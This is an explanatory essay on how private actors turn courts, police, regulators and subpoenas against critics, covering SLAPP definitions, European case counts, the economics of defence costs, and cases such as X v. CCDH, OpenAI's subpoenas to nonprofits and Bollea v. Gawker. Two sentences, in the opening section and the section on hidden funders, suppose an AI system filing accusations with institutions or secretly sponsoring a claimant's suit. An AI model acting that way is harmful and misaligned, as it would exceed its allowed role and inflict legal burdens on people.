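# How private actors use courts, police and regulators against their critics

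## The methods and what they have in common

Private individuals and companies can get state institutions to act against their critics. They can sue a critic, file a criminal complaint with the police or a prosecutor, or report the critic to a regulator. They can also falsely report a violent emergency at the critic's home so that armed police go there, a practice known as swatting. In all four cases, the private actor makes an accusation and relies on the institution's power to act on it. For example, a property developer has no power to make a neighbour hand over her emails or pay him damages, but just by filing a lawsuit he can start a case in which a court could order her to do either.

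Courts, police and regulators each give people a channel for bringing an accusation to the state. People who really have suffered a libel, a theft or a poisoned well need such a channel, and many would be turned away if they had to prove their case fully at the start. Each channel therefore accepts the accusation first and tests it later. The channels differ in their screen, the check an institution makes before it imposes a burden on the person accused (the target). An AI system without legal powers could in principle also use these channels, by writing an accusation and sending it to an institution that has those powers.

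Lawfare is the use of legal proceedings as a weapon against an opponent. Governments and private actors both use it, and people apply the word loosely. One British MP told Parliament in 2024 that lawsuits against critics were just lawfare, legal threats, intimidation or bullying by another name. Wragg (2024) calls terms like these vague and unhelpful in *SLAPPs in England and Wales*, a critique of the campaign against such suits.

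A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit whose main effect is to burden someone for speaking on a public matter, whatever its legal merit. Calling a suit a SLAPP therefore does not settle whether the claimant was wrong to sue. According to the encyclopedia entry *Strategic Lawsuits against Public Participation*, the term comes from two University of Denver professors, the sociologist Penelope Canan and the lawyer George Pring, who began studying these cases in 1984. Their 1988 paper *Strategic Lawsuits Against Public Participation* described suits that claim injury from citizens' efforts to influence the government or sway voters on an issue of public significance. The typical filer was a developer suing residents who had objected to a building plan. In *Studying Strategic Lawsuits Against Public Participation* (1988), they noted that filers were asking judges,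 with some success, to penalize activity that the US Constitution presumptively protects.

### Four channels compared

The table gives the usual pattern in Europe and North America. National rules vary a good deal, and the entries are simplifications.

| | Lawsuit | Criminal complaint | Regulatory complaint | Emergency call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may use it** | Anyone who claims a legal injury | Usually anyone; for some offences only the injured person | Usually anyone | Anyone with a phone |
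| **Cost to start** | A court fee, sometimes scaled to the sum claimed, plus any lawyer's fee | Usually nothing, unless the complainant also conducts the prosecution | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| **Identity check** | The claimant normally has to give a name; courts rarely verify it at filing | Police usually take the complainant's details, though many forces accept anonymous reports | Often none; many agencies accept anonymous tips | The operator may see a number and location, which callers can disguise |
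| **Screen before the burden** | Often none on the merits: the target has to answer first | Police, a prosecutor or a judge decide whether to proceed | Agency staff decide whether to look into it | A call-taker's quick judgement |
| **Speed** | Weeks, until an answer is due | Days to many months | Usually weeks or months | Minutes |
| **Risk to a false user** | An order to pay costs, court sanctions, sometimes a countersuit | Prosecution for false accusation | Prosecution for a knowingly false statement, if the agency can identify the sender | Prosecution, if police can trace the caller |

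A lawsuit is usually the most expensive method to start and the hardest to use anonymously, but the target may have to hire a lawyer before anyone examines the merits of the case. Criminal and regulatory complaints are cheap to file, but an official has to decide whether to take them up, and that decision is the target's main protection. Emergency services have almost no time to check a report, and they send officers first because someone could die while they verify it.

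### How the process punishes

A target can win and still be worse off than if nobody had complained. Someone who is sued has to respond or risk losing by default, and responding takes money and months of attention before a judge decides whether the claim has merit. A doctor under investigation by a licensing body has to produce records and may have to tell an employer. A family facing armed police at the door has already been through the worst by the time the officers learn that the call was false. Roberts Lyer and Maassen, in *SLAPPs and other Legal Threats Against Academics*, a brief for the Council of Europe, use the phrase "process as punishment" for legal action that drains scholars whatever its chance of success.

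Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative outlet Bellingcat, gives an example from his own life in Prospect's *We need to talk about the lawyers who threaten free speech*. In December 2021 Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman already under British, EU and US sanctions, sued him in England over a handful of tweets. The tweets linked Prigozhin to the Wagner Group, a private military company. Prigozhin's law firm withdrew in March 2022, and in May the court struck out the claim because he had not complied with its orders. That September he publicly admitted that he had founded Wagner. Higgins had won in every practical sense, and his legal fees came to about £70,000, with no realistic prospect of recovering them from a sanctioned man who died the following year. (How such bills arise, and how claimants can exploit them, is a matter of procedure and of who pays the winner's costs.)

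Wragg, by contrast, thinks the present system is working because English judges struck out several of the suits that campaigners complain about. Those rulings do show that the courts can recognise a bad claim. But Higgins's claim was also struck out, and only after the money had been spent. Whether such a system works depends on whether it is judged by the final ruling or by the legal costs of reaching it.

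Long proceedings do similar damage. Albeu's *More than 50% of freedom of expression cases show indicators* (2026) reported that the legal experts Dorian Matlija and Irena Dule studied Albanian court decisions on freedom of expression and found proceedings that had lasted many years, in one case up to 17. Matlija argued that a journalist may start to censor herself during those years even if she eventually wins.

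### When a complaint is an abuse

None of this makes the complaint wrongful. A person whom a newspaper has falsely accused of fraud has every right to sue, even though the suit also puts the newspaper through an expensive process. Canan and Pring conceded in their 1996 book, which Wragg quotes, that "most lawsuits intimidate." A filing made to vindicate a right can look just like one made to silence someone.

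A safeguard against abusive suits can also burden people with a serious grievance. In *DC v RR*, a California case that Wragg retells, the parents of a 15-year-old boy sued schoolmates who had posted threats and homophobic abuse on his website. The defendants filed an anti-SLAPP motion, a request to dismiss a suit over public speech at an early stage. They lost at first instance and on appeal, though one appeal judge would have treated a threat to kill the boy as protected speech. The appeal ruling came almost five years after the family sued.

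Lawmakers and campaigners have tried to distinguish abusive claims from legitimate ones by looking at the claimant's motive, the merit of the claim and the imbalance of power between the parties. Motive is probably closest to what most people mean by abuse, but it is the hardest to prove because few claimants write down an intention to harm. Under an English statute of 2023, which covers only speech about economic crime, courts consider whether the claimant intended to cause distress, expense or other harm beyond what properly conducted litigation ordinarily brings. The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe, a network of more than 110 non-governmental organisations, acknowledges the difficulty of proving motive in *A 2024 Report on SLAPPs in Europe* (2024), which calls the SLAPP label "a value judgement" because an observer can only infer an improper purpose from the circumstances.

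Merit is easier for a judge to assess, but a test based on merit alone lets through a suit with a small valid core and an enormous demand. Wragg reads Canan and Pring as objecting to claims that are baseless or out of all proportion, but Pring said in an interview, Multinational Monitor's *SLAPPing Back for Democracy* (1998), that their concern was the effect on public participation, without taking sides on the merits. The two accounts are compatible if most of the suits Canan and Pring found were weak but weakness was never part of their definition.

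Imbalance of power is the most visible of these signs but the least reliable on its own, because rich people are sometimes libelled and hopeless claims also come from poor people.

The EU's Anti-SLAPP Directive of 2024 combines the tests. European Law Blog's *Abusing the Courts to Silence the Public* explains that, under Article 4(3) of the directive, proceedings are abusive when their main purpose is to prevent, restrict or penalise public participation and they pursue unfounded claims. Article 4(3) mentions an imbalance of power as a frequent feature, not a requirement. The UK Anti-SLAPP Coalition's model law is much wider. It would cover a suit over public participation that has "some features" of an abuse of process, such as an excessive demand or aggressive threats before filing, without requiring proof of an improper purpose. Wragg objects that it could cover a claimant who wanted only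 to clear her name.

An invented case shows how far the answers differ. A quarry company has applied to extend its pit. Anna Lind, a retired nurse, writes on the village website that the company has poured arsenic into the stream. There was a spill, but it was diesel. Two customers have cancelled orders because of the arsenic story. The company sues Lind for defamation and demands €400,000. One of its directors has told a colleague by email that the suit should keep her away from the planning hearing.

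The suit is an abuse if judged by motive, provided that somebody finds the email. It is at most partly an abuse if judged by merit, since the statement was false and did real damage, and only the sum demanded looks indefensible. It is suspect from the first day if judged by imbalance of power. Lind would probably fail the directive's combined test, assuming the case fell within the directive, unless the court treated the excessive part of the demand as an unfounded claim. The British model law would very likely protect her.

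Suppose instead that the claimant is a self-employed haulier with no more money than Lind. He sincerely believes that she has ruined his name, though she only repeated an official inspection report correctly. His motive is honest and there is no significant imbalance between them, but his claim is hopeless. Lind's legal bill might be much the same in both versions. A definition based on effect could therefore cover both suits. This makes it useful for describing what happens to targets, but less useful to a judge, who cannot observe the effect when the claim arrives.

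### The count in Europe

The dispute over definitions affects every published count of SLAPPs, because someone has to decide which cases qualify. The most widely cited European count comes from the coalition CASE. SafeJournalists' *2025 Report* reproduces CASE's summary of the fourth edition of that count, which documents 1,303 cases in 43 countries for 2010–2024, including 167 filed in 2024.

Businesses and politicians sue most often. According to CASE, businesses and businesspeople brought 45.2% of the cases filed in 2023 alone, and politicians brought 35.5%. Individual journalists are the most common targets, ahead of media outlets, editors, activists and NGOs. Of the cases filed up to the end of 2023, 64.3% were civil suits and 21.7% were criminal. Most cases are domestic, with both parties and the court in the same country.

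The coalition finds its cases by snowball sampling, in which each contact leads to further contacts. Member organisations report suits they know of, some targets report their own, and researchers add cases from press reports and judgments. The compilers then check each case against a list of typical features. They leave out threats that never reached a court, suits they cannot verify, and criminal or administrative cases the authorities began on their own initiative.

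This method suits a coalition that wants to document a problem and help the people caught in it. It cannot measure the rate of abusive suits, because nobody knows how many suits against public speech were filed or what share of the abusive ones reached the compilers. The compilers may have missed many. Blueprint for Free Speech's *CASE Report 2025* notes that the Croatian Journalists' Association counted at least 696 active lawsuits against journalists and media in Croatia. CASE's 2023 edition listed 54 SLAPPs there for 2010–2022. Many of the 696 may be ordinary disputes, but no one has separated those from the abusive suits.

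The trend is hard to read for the same reason. Of the 254 cases added between the third and fourth editions, 167 dated from 2024 and 87 were older suits that had newly come to light. When the coalition first counted each year's cases, it found 161 filed in 2022, 166 in 2023 and 167 in 2024. That is nearly flat, although the coalition became stricter about excluding state censorship cases over the same period. ABC Color's *Federación de Periodistas, preocupada por el retraso de normas* (2026) reports that Corinne Vella of the Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation, which compiles the reports, said a growing number of identified cases can also be a sign of greater awareness.

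Comparisons between countries need the same caution. Germany had 20 documented cases in 2024, second only to Italy's 21, but a German contact point for people facing such suits opened in May of that year. CMPF's *Malta 2026* (2026), a report on media freedom, ranks Malta first in Europe for SLAPPs per head. The ranking may well be right, but the foundation that compiles the database is Maltese and presumably hears of more cases at home. It is named after an investigative journalist killed by a car bomb in 2017. Sources differ even on how many suits were pending against her. Columbia Journalism Review gives 42 civil libel suits, while CASE gives 48 "vexatious" ones.

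Wragg, whose work the Society of Media Lawyers funded, went through the coalition's British entries one by one. He found 26 entries in the public database, where the 2023 report had claimed 29, and only 19 after he removed duplicates. He also disputes most of the labels. One entry is EDF Energy's threatened £5 million claim against climate protesters who had occupied a power station. Campaigners see a huge company threatening activists with ruin. Wragg answers that the company, which later dropped the matter, had a properly arguable case because 21 of the protesters had admitted aggravated trespass. The duplicates are clearly errors, but the dispute over labels is mostly about whether to judge a claim by its legal merit or by the power of the party making it. Wragg's check of the British entries also cannot show how accurate the lists for the other 40-odd countries are.

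The Albanian study avoids part of the problem by starting from a defined set of cases, so its percentages are shares of a known total. Matlija and Dule examined 333 decisions on freedom of expression from 2022 to July 2026. They found signs of a possible SLAPP in 171 and classed 50, or 15% of the total, as high-risk. The study still covers only disputes that produced a court decision and, according to Albeu, Matlija and Dule caution that such signs do not prove an intent to silence anyone.

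## Lawsuits that punish through the cost of defence

A defendant pays legal bills at each stage of a lawsuit, and most of those stages come before a court decides who was right. Hannaford-Agor and Waters (2013), in *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation*, estimated these costs by stage for US state courts. In 2012 they asked members of the American Board of Trial Advocates, a society of experienced trial lawyers, how many hours a typical case takes at each stage, and 312 lawyers answered at least part of the survey. The median contract case took 367 hours of legal work and cost about $91,000 per side. The survey covered six kinds of case but not defamation, so the contract figures are only a stand-in for a suit over speech.

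The table splits that sum by each stage's share of the hours. The split is approximate because hourly rates and expert fees vary between stages, and the rounded shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Stage of a contract case | Share of hours | Hours | Approximate cost per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or answering the case, including procedural motions to dismiss | 10% | 37 | $9,000 |
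| Discovery | 24% | 88 | $22,000 |
| Settlement talks | 7% | 26 | $6,000 |
| Pretrial motions | 14% | 51 | $13,000 |
| Trial | 39% | 143 | $35,000 |
| After the verdict, including any appeal | 8% | 29 | $7,000 |

Costs vary widely from case to case. For a car-accident case that went through trial, the estimates ranged from about $18,000 per side at the 25th percentile to $109,000 at the 75th. Lawyers' rates have risen since 2012.

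### From the threat letter to the appeal

A dispute over a publication often begins with a lawyer's letter that demands a retraction and sets a deadline. A reply takes at least a few hours of legal advice. A critic with liability insurance may also have to tell the insurer, which may take the letter into account when it next prices the policy. If the critic deletes the post at this point, the dispute leaves no court record.

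Once the claimant files a complaint, the target usually has a few weeks to respond and can lose by default if she doesn't. Her cheapest way out is a motion to dismiss, in which she argues that the claim fails in law even if everything the claimant alleges is true. If the court agrees, she may pay only about a tenth of what a full defence would cost. But a sufficiently skilled claimant can draft a complaint that survives such a motion, as *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) points out. The target then has to gather evidence, which is much more expensive.

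During discovery, the parties can compel each other to hand over documents and testify. For a journalist or campaigner, this can mean searching years of email and arguing over which sources to protect. The Federal Judicial Center's *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (2010), based on a survey of lawyers in US federal cases, found higher costs where more money was at stake, the case lasted longer, both sides requested electronic documents, or the case went to trial. These are correlations, but a claimant can influence all four factors by claiming a large sum, requesting more documents and refusing to settle.

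Trial is the most expensive stage, and an appeal can add years even when it adds little to the lawyers' hours. The rules on when a party may appeal also affect the cost of defence. In August 2026, a federal appeals panel held in *California v. Meta* that Meta could not immediately appeal a lower court's refusal to apply Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026). EFF worries that small services will have to fight an expensive case before a higher court can rule that the law protected them all along.

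### The target's choice

Faced with this bill, a target can stand firm or retreat. Let C be the cost of defence, p the chance of losing, r the share of her costs that she recovers if she wins, and J the damages she pays if she loses. The expected cost of standing firm is

C − (1 − p)·r·C + p·J

The target of a suit pays her defence costs, C, whether she wins or loses. If she wins, with probability 1 − p, she recovers a share r of those costs. If she loses, she also pays the judgment, J. Let V be the value to her of continuing to speak. A target who thinks only about money retreats when her expected cost exceeds V, provided the claimant will drop the suit in return.

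Suppose the quarry company sues Anna Lind, the invented critic of the quarry, although she only repeated an official inspection report correctly. Her defence would cost €100,000, none of which she would recover, and she has a 5% chance of losing and paying another €50,000. The expected cost of standing firm is therefore 100,000 + 0.05 × 50,000 = €102,500. She values her freedom to go on criticising the quarry at €40,000, so she retreats even though she has a 95% chance of winning.

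The merit of the claim has little effect on Lind's expected cost, because the risk of damages accounts for only €2,500 of the €102,500. If the company's chance of winning were 50% instead of 5%, that cost would rise by about 22%, to €125,000.

Recovering costs matters far more. If Lind could recover all her costs after a win, her expected cost would fall to €7,500 and she would stand firm. The break-even point is a recovery of about 66%. (In countries where the loser pays both sides' lawyers, J would also have to include the company's legal costs.) Even full recovery helps only a target who can find €100,000 in the meantime and then collect it from the claimant. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat could not realistically collect from Prigozhin.

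V is also smaller than it looks, because Lind counts only what information about the stream is worth to her. It may benefit the whole village and could be worth millions, but she alone pays the legal bill. This is probably the strongest economic reason to worry about such suits, since a decision that is sensible for the critic can leave the public much worse off.

Money already spent is gone, so at each stage of the case Lind should compare V only with what she still has to pay. Once she has spent more than €62,500, the remaining expected cost falls below €40,000 and it makes sense for her to finish. The company therefore has the most leverage at the start.

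People do not decide by this formula alone. Some fight on principle at ruinous cost. Others give in long before the formula would favour it, because even a 5% chance of losing a house is too much for them. The example also leaves out Lind's own time and worry, which would make defending the case a greater burden.

### Why a hopeless suit can pay

The company's calculation is different because it stands to gain from Lind's silence. Suppose it expects that silence to be worth €300,000, because the planning authority would then approve the pit sooner. The threat letter and complaint cost €10,000, and fighting to the end would cost another €100,000. If the company plans to drop the case as soon as Lind resists, and will not have to pay her costs, it risks only €10,000. The suit is then worth filing if there is more than about a 3% chance that she retreats. If the company is committed to going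 to trial when she resists, that chance must be above about 27%, assuming that it gains her silence only if she retreats and damages only if it wins. In both cases, the suit can be worth filing even if the company does not expect a favourable judgment.

Lind might refuse to give way if she knows that the company would never take so weak a case to trial.

Rosenberg and Shavell explained how a claimant seeking money can profit from a suit he would never take to trial. In their main example, filing costs him $25 and a trial would cost him $100. He would have a 1% chance of winning $1,000 at trial, an expected gain of $10, so he would not go through with it. The defendant knows this, but she would have to spend $200 on a defence before he gave up, and she would lose $1,000 by default if she did nothing. She therefore pays when he offers to settle for $180, and would have paid anything up to $200.

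A claimant who would not go to trial still gains by filing whenever the filing cost is below both the defendant's cost of defence and the amount at stake. He may not even need to file. If the defendant knows he is willing to, she will settle when he threatens to sue, for slightly less than she would pay after he filed.

The same reasoning applies when the company wants silence, except that Lind gives up her freedom to speak instead of $180. She will do so if that freedom is worth less to her than the cost of the defence. The company may value her silence at many times what her freedom to speak is worth to her, which leaves room for a bargain that a claimant seeking only money would not have.

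The result requires that a defendant who does nothing loses, that courts do little to filter out weak claims at the start, and that the defendant has to spend her money before the claimant spends most of his. Rosenberg and Shavell thought these conditions realistic in the United States in 1985, when it cost $60 to file a civil case in federal court in Massachusetts and judges were reluctant to penalise lawyers for baseless claims. Their model also assumes that both sides know all the costs and odds and that neither minds risk. A defendant who minds risk would usually be more willing to settle.

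The most important assumption in Rosenberg and Shavell's model is that each side pays its own lawyers. They found that if the loser had to pay both sides' costs, no claimant in the model would file a suit he was unwilling to take to trial, because the defendant could resist at no cost. They did not think this was enough reason to recommend the rule, because it would also encourage people with strong cases to sue and might increase litigation overall. They also noted that winners in Britain usually do not recover their full costs. A claimant who badly wants to silence a critic may be willing to pay the other side's costs.

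Lucian Bebchuk, also at Harvard, offered another explanation of why a threat to sue can be credible. *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (1996) starts from the fact that litigants pay over time, which gives a claimant repeated chances to reconsider. In an invented example, a claimant expects a judgment of €70,000 but would have to spend €100,000 to get it, so the whole suit loses money. If the work is divided into two stages that cost each side €50,000, the claimant would go on after the first, because he would spend another €50,000 to reach a judgment worth €70,000. The defendant would still face €50,000 in fees plus the expected €70,000. They would settle somewhere between €20,000 and €120,000, or at €70,000 if they split the difference. Because the claimant can expect that settlement, the first €50,000 is worth spending too, and the threat is credible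 from the beginning.

Bebchuk concluded in *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996) that dividing the costs more finely can strengthen the claimant's position and never weakens it. But with equal costs and an even split, as in the example, each stage has to cost the claimant less than the judgment he expects. The quarry company expects a judgment of €2,500 against Lind, so it would have to divide its €100,000 into more than 40 stages. Bebchuk's theory probably explains claims of moderate strength better than hopeless ones, for which more of the explanation has to come from the value of silence or the order in which the two sides pay.

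*Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) reviews further reasons why a suit expected to lose money at trial can still produce a settlement. The defendant may not know how weak the claimant's case is. Later evidence may strengthen the case, so a claimant may file partly to see what turns up. A lawyer on a retainer or a contingency fee can make it cheap for the client to continue. A claimant may also have a reputation for going to trial that backing down would damage. This reputation is especially important to a rich claimant with many critics, because a suit that loses money against one of them may quiet the others.

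Defendants can also build a reputation for fighting. Rosenberg and Shavell noted that someone who expects many weak suits may benefit from fighting an early one at a loss to discourage the rest. A newspaper can do this much more easily than a retired nurse who expects to face only one lawsuit in her life.

Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed that defendants should be able to stop courts from enforcing any settlement of the case. A claimant who cannot collect a settlement has no reason to sue just to get one. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, objected that the option would block deserving claimants too. The 1985 paper describes someone who might suffer in this way, a claimant with a 70% chance of winning $300 who would have to spend $250 to get it, and whose only realistic hope is a settlement. The proposal would also do little for critics such as Lind, because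 once she has deleted her post, the company has what it wanted, whether or not a court would enforce the settlement.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

Courts rarely say outright that a company sued to punish a critic. A US federal judge said this in March 2024, in a case that is still open.

In July 2023, X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, in federal court in California. The group had published reports accusing the company's social media platform X, formerly Twitter, of letting hate speech and misinformation spread after Elon Musk bought it. According to Kolodny, in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*, the company accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. The legal claims concerned how the group had obtained its data. They included breach of contract and violation of the Computer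 Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, according to Nayar's post for EFF. X said the group had broken its terms of service by scraping the platform, or collecting its public data with automated tools.

Suing for breach of contract instead of defamation let X avoid the question of whether the report was false, because a contract claim depends only on whether the researchers broke a promise. Yet X sought compensation for advertising revenue that it said it had lost because advertisers reacted to the research.

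Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's case on 25 March 2024, relying on California's anti-SLAPP law. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" and called X's motivation evident. Roth, reporting for The Verge, quoted him as finding that X wanted to punish the group for publications that criticised the company. Breyer saw a further sign of this intention in a similar suit that X had filed in November 2023 against Media Matters, another watchdog.

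X appealed the following month, according to Reuters' *Musk's X Corp appeals dismissal of lawsuit against anti-hate group* (2024). It argued that the suit concerned unlawful access to its data and would stand whatever CCDH had published, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. X described CCDH as activists who had scraped and manipulated data to damage its business, and denied that this was newsgathering. MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers* reported that X said in a later brief that the case was about "data security" and put its lost advertising revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. CCDH replied that the complaint was really about its critical reports, whatever legal labels X had attached, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*.

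The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, EFF and two American Civil Liberties Union organisations supported CCDH in a friend-of-the-court brief, a submission from non-parties. They argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism and collect damages for harm to their reputation. The institute also stressed that researchers can hardly study social media independently without automatically collecting public data.

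X's argument has some basis. A platform has a real interest in controlling automated access, and publishing something important afterwards does not excuse a group that breaks a contract. The weakness is in the damages X claimed. Money spent on repairing a security breach would be a loss from scraping, but advertisers who leave after reading a report are responding to its content. That fits Breyer's reading better than X's, though an appeals court could still disagree about the law or about how much a judge may infer so early in a case.

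The trial judge dismissed the case within about eight months, but CCDH has since had to defend that dismissal on appeal for two and a half years. The dismissal spared it the cost of discovery and trial during that time. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard oral argument on 30 September 2026, and the Knight First Amendment Institute lists the case as awaiting a decision.

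The economic models only partly identify X's motive. A claimant who was only bluffing would have dropped the case when CCDH fought back, but X did not. Its persistence is equally consistent with wanting a reputation for suing its critics and with sincerely believing it has a good claim.

### Several courts and personal defendants

The Media Matters dispute shows how a claimant can increase a defendant's burden by suing in several places. X pursued defamation claims against the group in this way for 15 months before Media Matters, relying on a contractual right, asked for the cases to be heard together in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters' Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). A judge in California agreed to block X's suit in Ireland. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted that order because Media Matters had waited too long and its delay had harmed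 X (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). Media Matters then had to defend the Irish case, having already litigated where it should be heard.

Defending many lawsuits costs less per suit when the suits are alike. Rosenberg and Shavell described a company facing 1,000 weak claims that raise the same issue. If the shared evidence costs $20,000 and each claim needs another $50 of work, the defence costs an average of $70 per claim, which may be less than a claimant pays to file. Claimants then lose their leverage because the defendant can reuse the same work for every claim.

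A claimant who wants to wear out one critic can file suits that differ enough to prevent her from sharing work between their defences. Suppose that Lind faces ten suits that would each cost €100,000 to defend alone, and that €80,000 of the work is common to all of them. In a single court, she could share that work and pay €280,000 in total. In ten countries, with separate lawyers, languages and laws, she might share almost nothing and pay close to €1 million. Her odds also get worse. If she has a 95% chance of winning each suit and the results are independent, she has about a 40% chance of losing at least one. Daphne Caruana Galizia, who had dozens of libel suits pending against her when she was killed, must have faced some version of this problem.

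A foreign suit can be legitimate. An online article may harm someone in several countries, and a claimant may reasonably choose the court where he lives or where most readers saw it. The choice looks worse when he has little connection to the place and chose it mainly because the defence will cost more there.

Claimants can also sue the writer instead of the employer, as Prigozhin did when he sued Higgins personally over the Wagner tweets. A publisher may have a lawyer on staff, an insurance policy and a commercial reason to defend its reporting, while the writer has a salary and perhaps a house. C and J in the formula may be the same for both, but the writer has far less money to pay them. An employer that promises to cover the costs removes most of the difference. Without such a promise, the writer may agree to retract an article that the publisher would have defended.

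### Subpoenas to critics outside the case

A claimant can impose legal costs on a critic without suing him. In US litigation, a party's lawyer can usually issue a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony, to people outside the case without asking a judge first. The recipient has to comply, negotiate or object, and most people need a lawyer for any of these. He faces no damages and has no case to win, so his loss is his legal costs minus whatever he can recover. He cannot end the matter by going silent. If a subpoena discourages criticism, it does so by making people wonder what their next report or campaign will cost them.

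In 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas on nonprofit critics, including the AI policy group Encode, during its litigation with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two subpoenas that August, one addressed to Encode and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy arrived as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. He accused OpenAI of intimidation in a post that spread widely in October.

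Encode had filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had backed SB 53, a California AI safety bill that has since become law. According to a passage reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a blog post strongly critical of OpenAI, the company demanded documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode. It also demanded communications involving Musk, Encode and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI. Calvin replied that no such documents existed.

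The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, received a nearly identical subpoena. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, learned of it on the evening of 19 August, when his roommate messaged him that a man was at their door with legal papers. The Midas Project had produced *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Johnston said that his group had never spoken to Musk or taken money from him, and that it had criticised Musk's AI company more harshly than it had OpenAI.

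OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected the charge of intimidation. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had sided with Musk early on and so became part of the wider legal dispute, and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. Kwon added that OpenAI had not sued Encode or Calvin, that sheriffs routinely serve subpoenas, and that the company had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how to harmonise it with other rules. Gizmodo, drawing on the San Francisco Standard, reported that OpenAI's leaders seemed to suspect a campaign against the company backed by Musk and Zuckerberg. OpenAI continued to accuse Musk of improper conduct. In April 2026, weeks before the trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California,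 Delaware* (2026).

OpenAI suspected Musk of secretly paying its critics, which is an ordinary reason to ask who funds them. That reason is strongest for Encode, which had filed a brief in the case, and weaker for the other nonprofits. At least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas, and six of them had no part in the suit, according to a summary by Particle News. In the subpoenas that reporters saw, OpenAI asked for information about donors and for every communication that mentioned Musk, Meta or Zuckerberg. A narrower request, for payments from Musk or his companies, would have tested OpenAI's suspicion at much less cost to the recipients. The breadth of the demands supports the nonprofits' complaint but cannot prove what OpenAI intended. Litigants often ask for too much at first and then bargain down.

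Some recipients reported harm beyond legal fees. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news coverage of the subpoena. No insurer has publicly given its side. If his account is right, a demand for documents in someone else's lawsuit left a one-person organisation without insurance against future legal action.

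## Hidden funders, hired firms and lawyers' duties

OpenAI suspected a rival of secretly paying its critics. People who sue critics can come under the same suspicion, because a court sees only the claimant and the claimant's lawyer, and the person who wants the critic punished may be neither of them. A sponsor is someone who pays for or arranges an action that another person brings.

A sponsor usually needs other people to supply what it lacks. Courts generally hear a claim only from someone who says the defendant wronged them, so a sponsor with a grudge but no claim has to find a named claimant who has one. An AI system acting as sponsor would have to do the same, because it cannot sue in its own name. If the sponsor is not rich, a separate funder may provide the money, which also makes it possible to refuse a low settlement. A law firm knows the procedure and gives the claim some credibility,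 since its lawyers answer to a regulator. Clients pay reputation firms to improve what appears about them online, and may never ask how the firms did it.

Suppose the quarry company doesn't sue Anna Lind itself but quietly pays the legal bills of the haulier who sincerely believes she has ruined his name. The judge would see a dispute between two people of modest means, brought by an honest claimant. The court file would show neither the company's improper motive nor the imbalance of power between the company and Lind.

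### Bollea v. Gawker

In October 2012 the gossip site Gawker published part of a secretly recorded video of the wrestler Terry Bollea, better known as Hulk Hogan, having sex with a friend's wife. Bollea sued for invasion of privacy. Gawker argued that the excerpt, less than two minutes long, was newsworthy because Bollea often talked publicly about his sex life. In March 2016 a Florida jury awarded him $140 million, including $25 million in punitive damages.

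Two months later, Forbes reported that the billionaire investor Peter Thiel had secretly paid for the suit. Thiel confirmed this to The New York Times and said he had spent about $10 million. In 2007 a Gawker blog had published an article announcing that he was gay. He said he had paid lawyers to look for people with claims against the company and was backing other cases, which he would not name. He did not expect to make money from any of them.

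Gawker could not afford the judgment or the bond, of up to $50 million, that Florida requires from a losing defendant who wants to hold off collection during an appeal. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2016 and sold its other sites to the broadcaster Univision for $135 million. Gawker.com closed in August. In November the company settled with Bollea for $31 million and dropped its appeal, so no higher court reviewed the verdict. Gawker had some reason to hope for a better result on appeal, because in 2014 a Florida appeals court had lifted an injunction against the post, finding that it dealt with a matter of public concern.

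Thiel's defenders point out that Bollea had not agreed to the filming or the publication, and that a jury that heard both sides found for him. Thiel later said that even a "single-digit millionaire" like Bollea had no effective access to the legal system. He was exaggerating, but a privacy case that takes more than three years to reach a verdict costs far more than most people could pay. Without a funder, Bollea might have had to accept a small settlement for a serious wrong.

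The case that Thiel acted out of revenge rests on how he chose his target. He looked for claims against one publisher that had written about him, rather than trying to help victims of privacy invasions in general. Bollea's lawyers also dropped a claim that might have obliged Gawker's insurer to contribute, which a claimant who mainly wanted to be paid would be unlikely to do. Thiel told The New York Times that his purpose was "less about revenge and more about specific deterrence". Deterring a publisher from further invasions of privacy is a respectable aim, but most of the people who lost their jobs when Gawker.com closed had nothing to do with the video.

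Both accounts can be true, because a vengeful sponsor can pay for a valid claim. Thiel's motive is no reason to think the jury was wrong about Bollea's privacy, but it matters to other publishers, who now have to consider that someone they offended years ago might pay for a stranger's suit. The models of weak lawsuits assume that each side knows what the other can spend, but because Thiel kept his funding secret, Gawker had to decide whether to settle without knowing that a billionaire was paying Bollea's lawyers.

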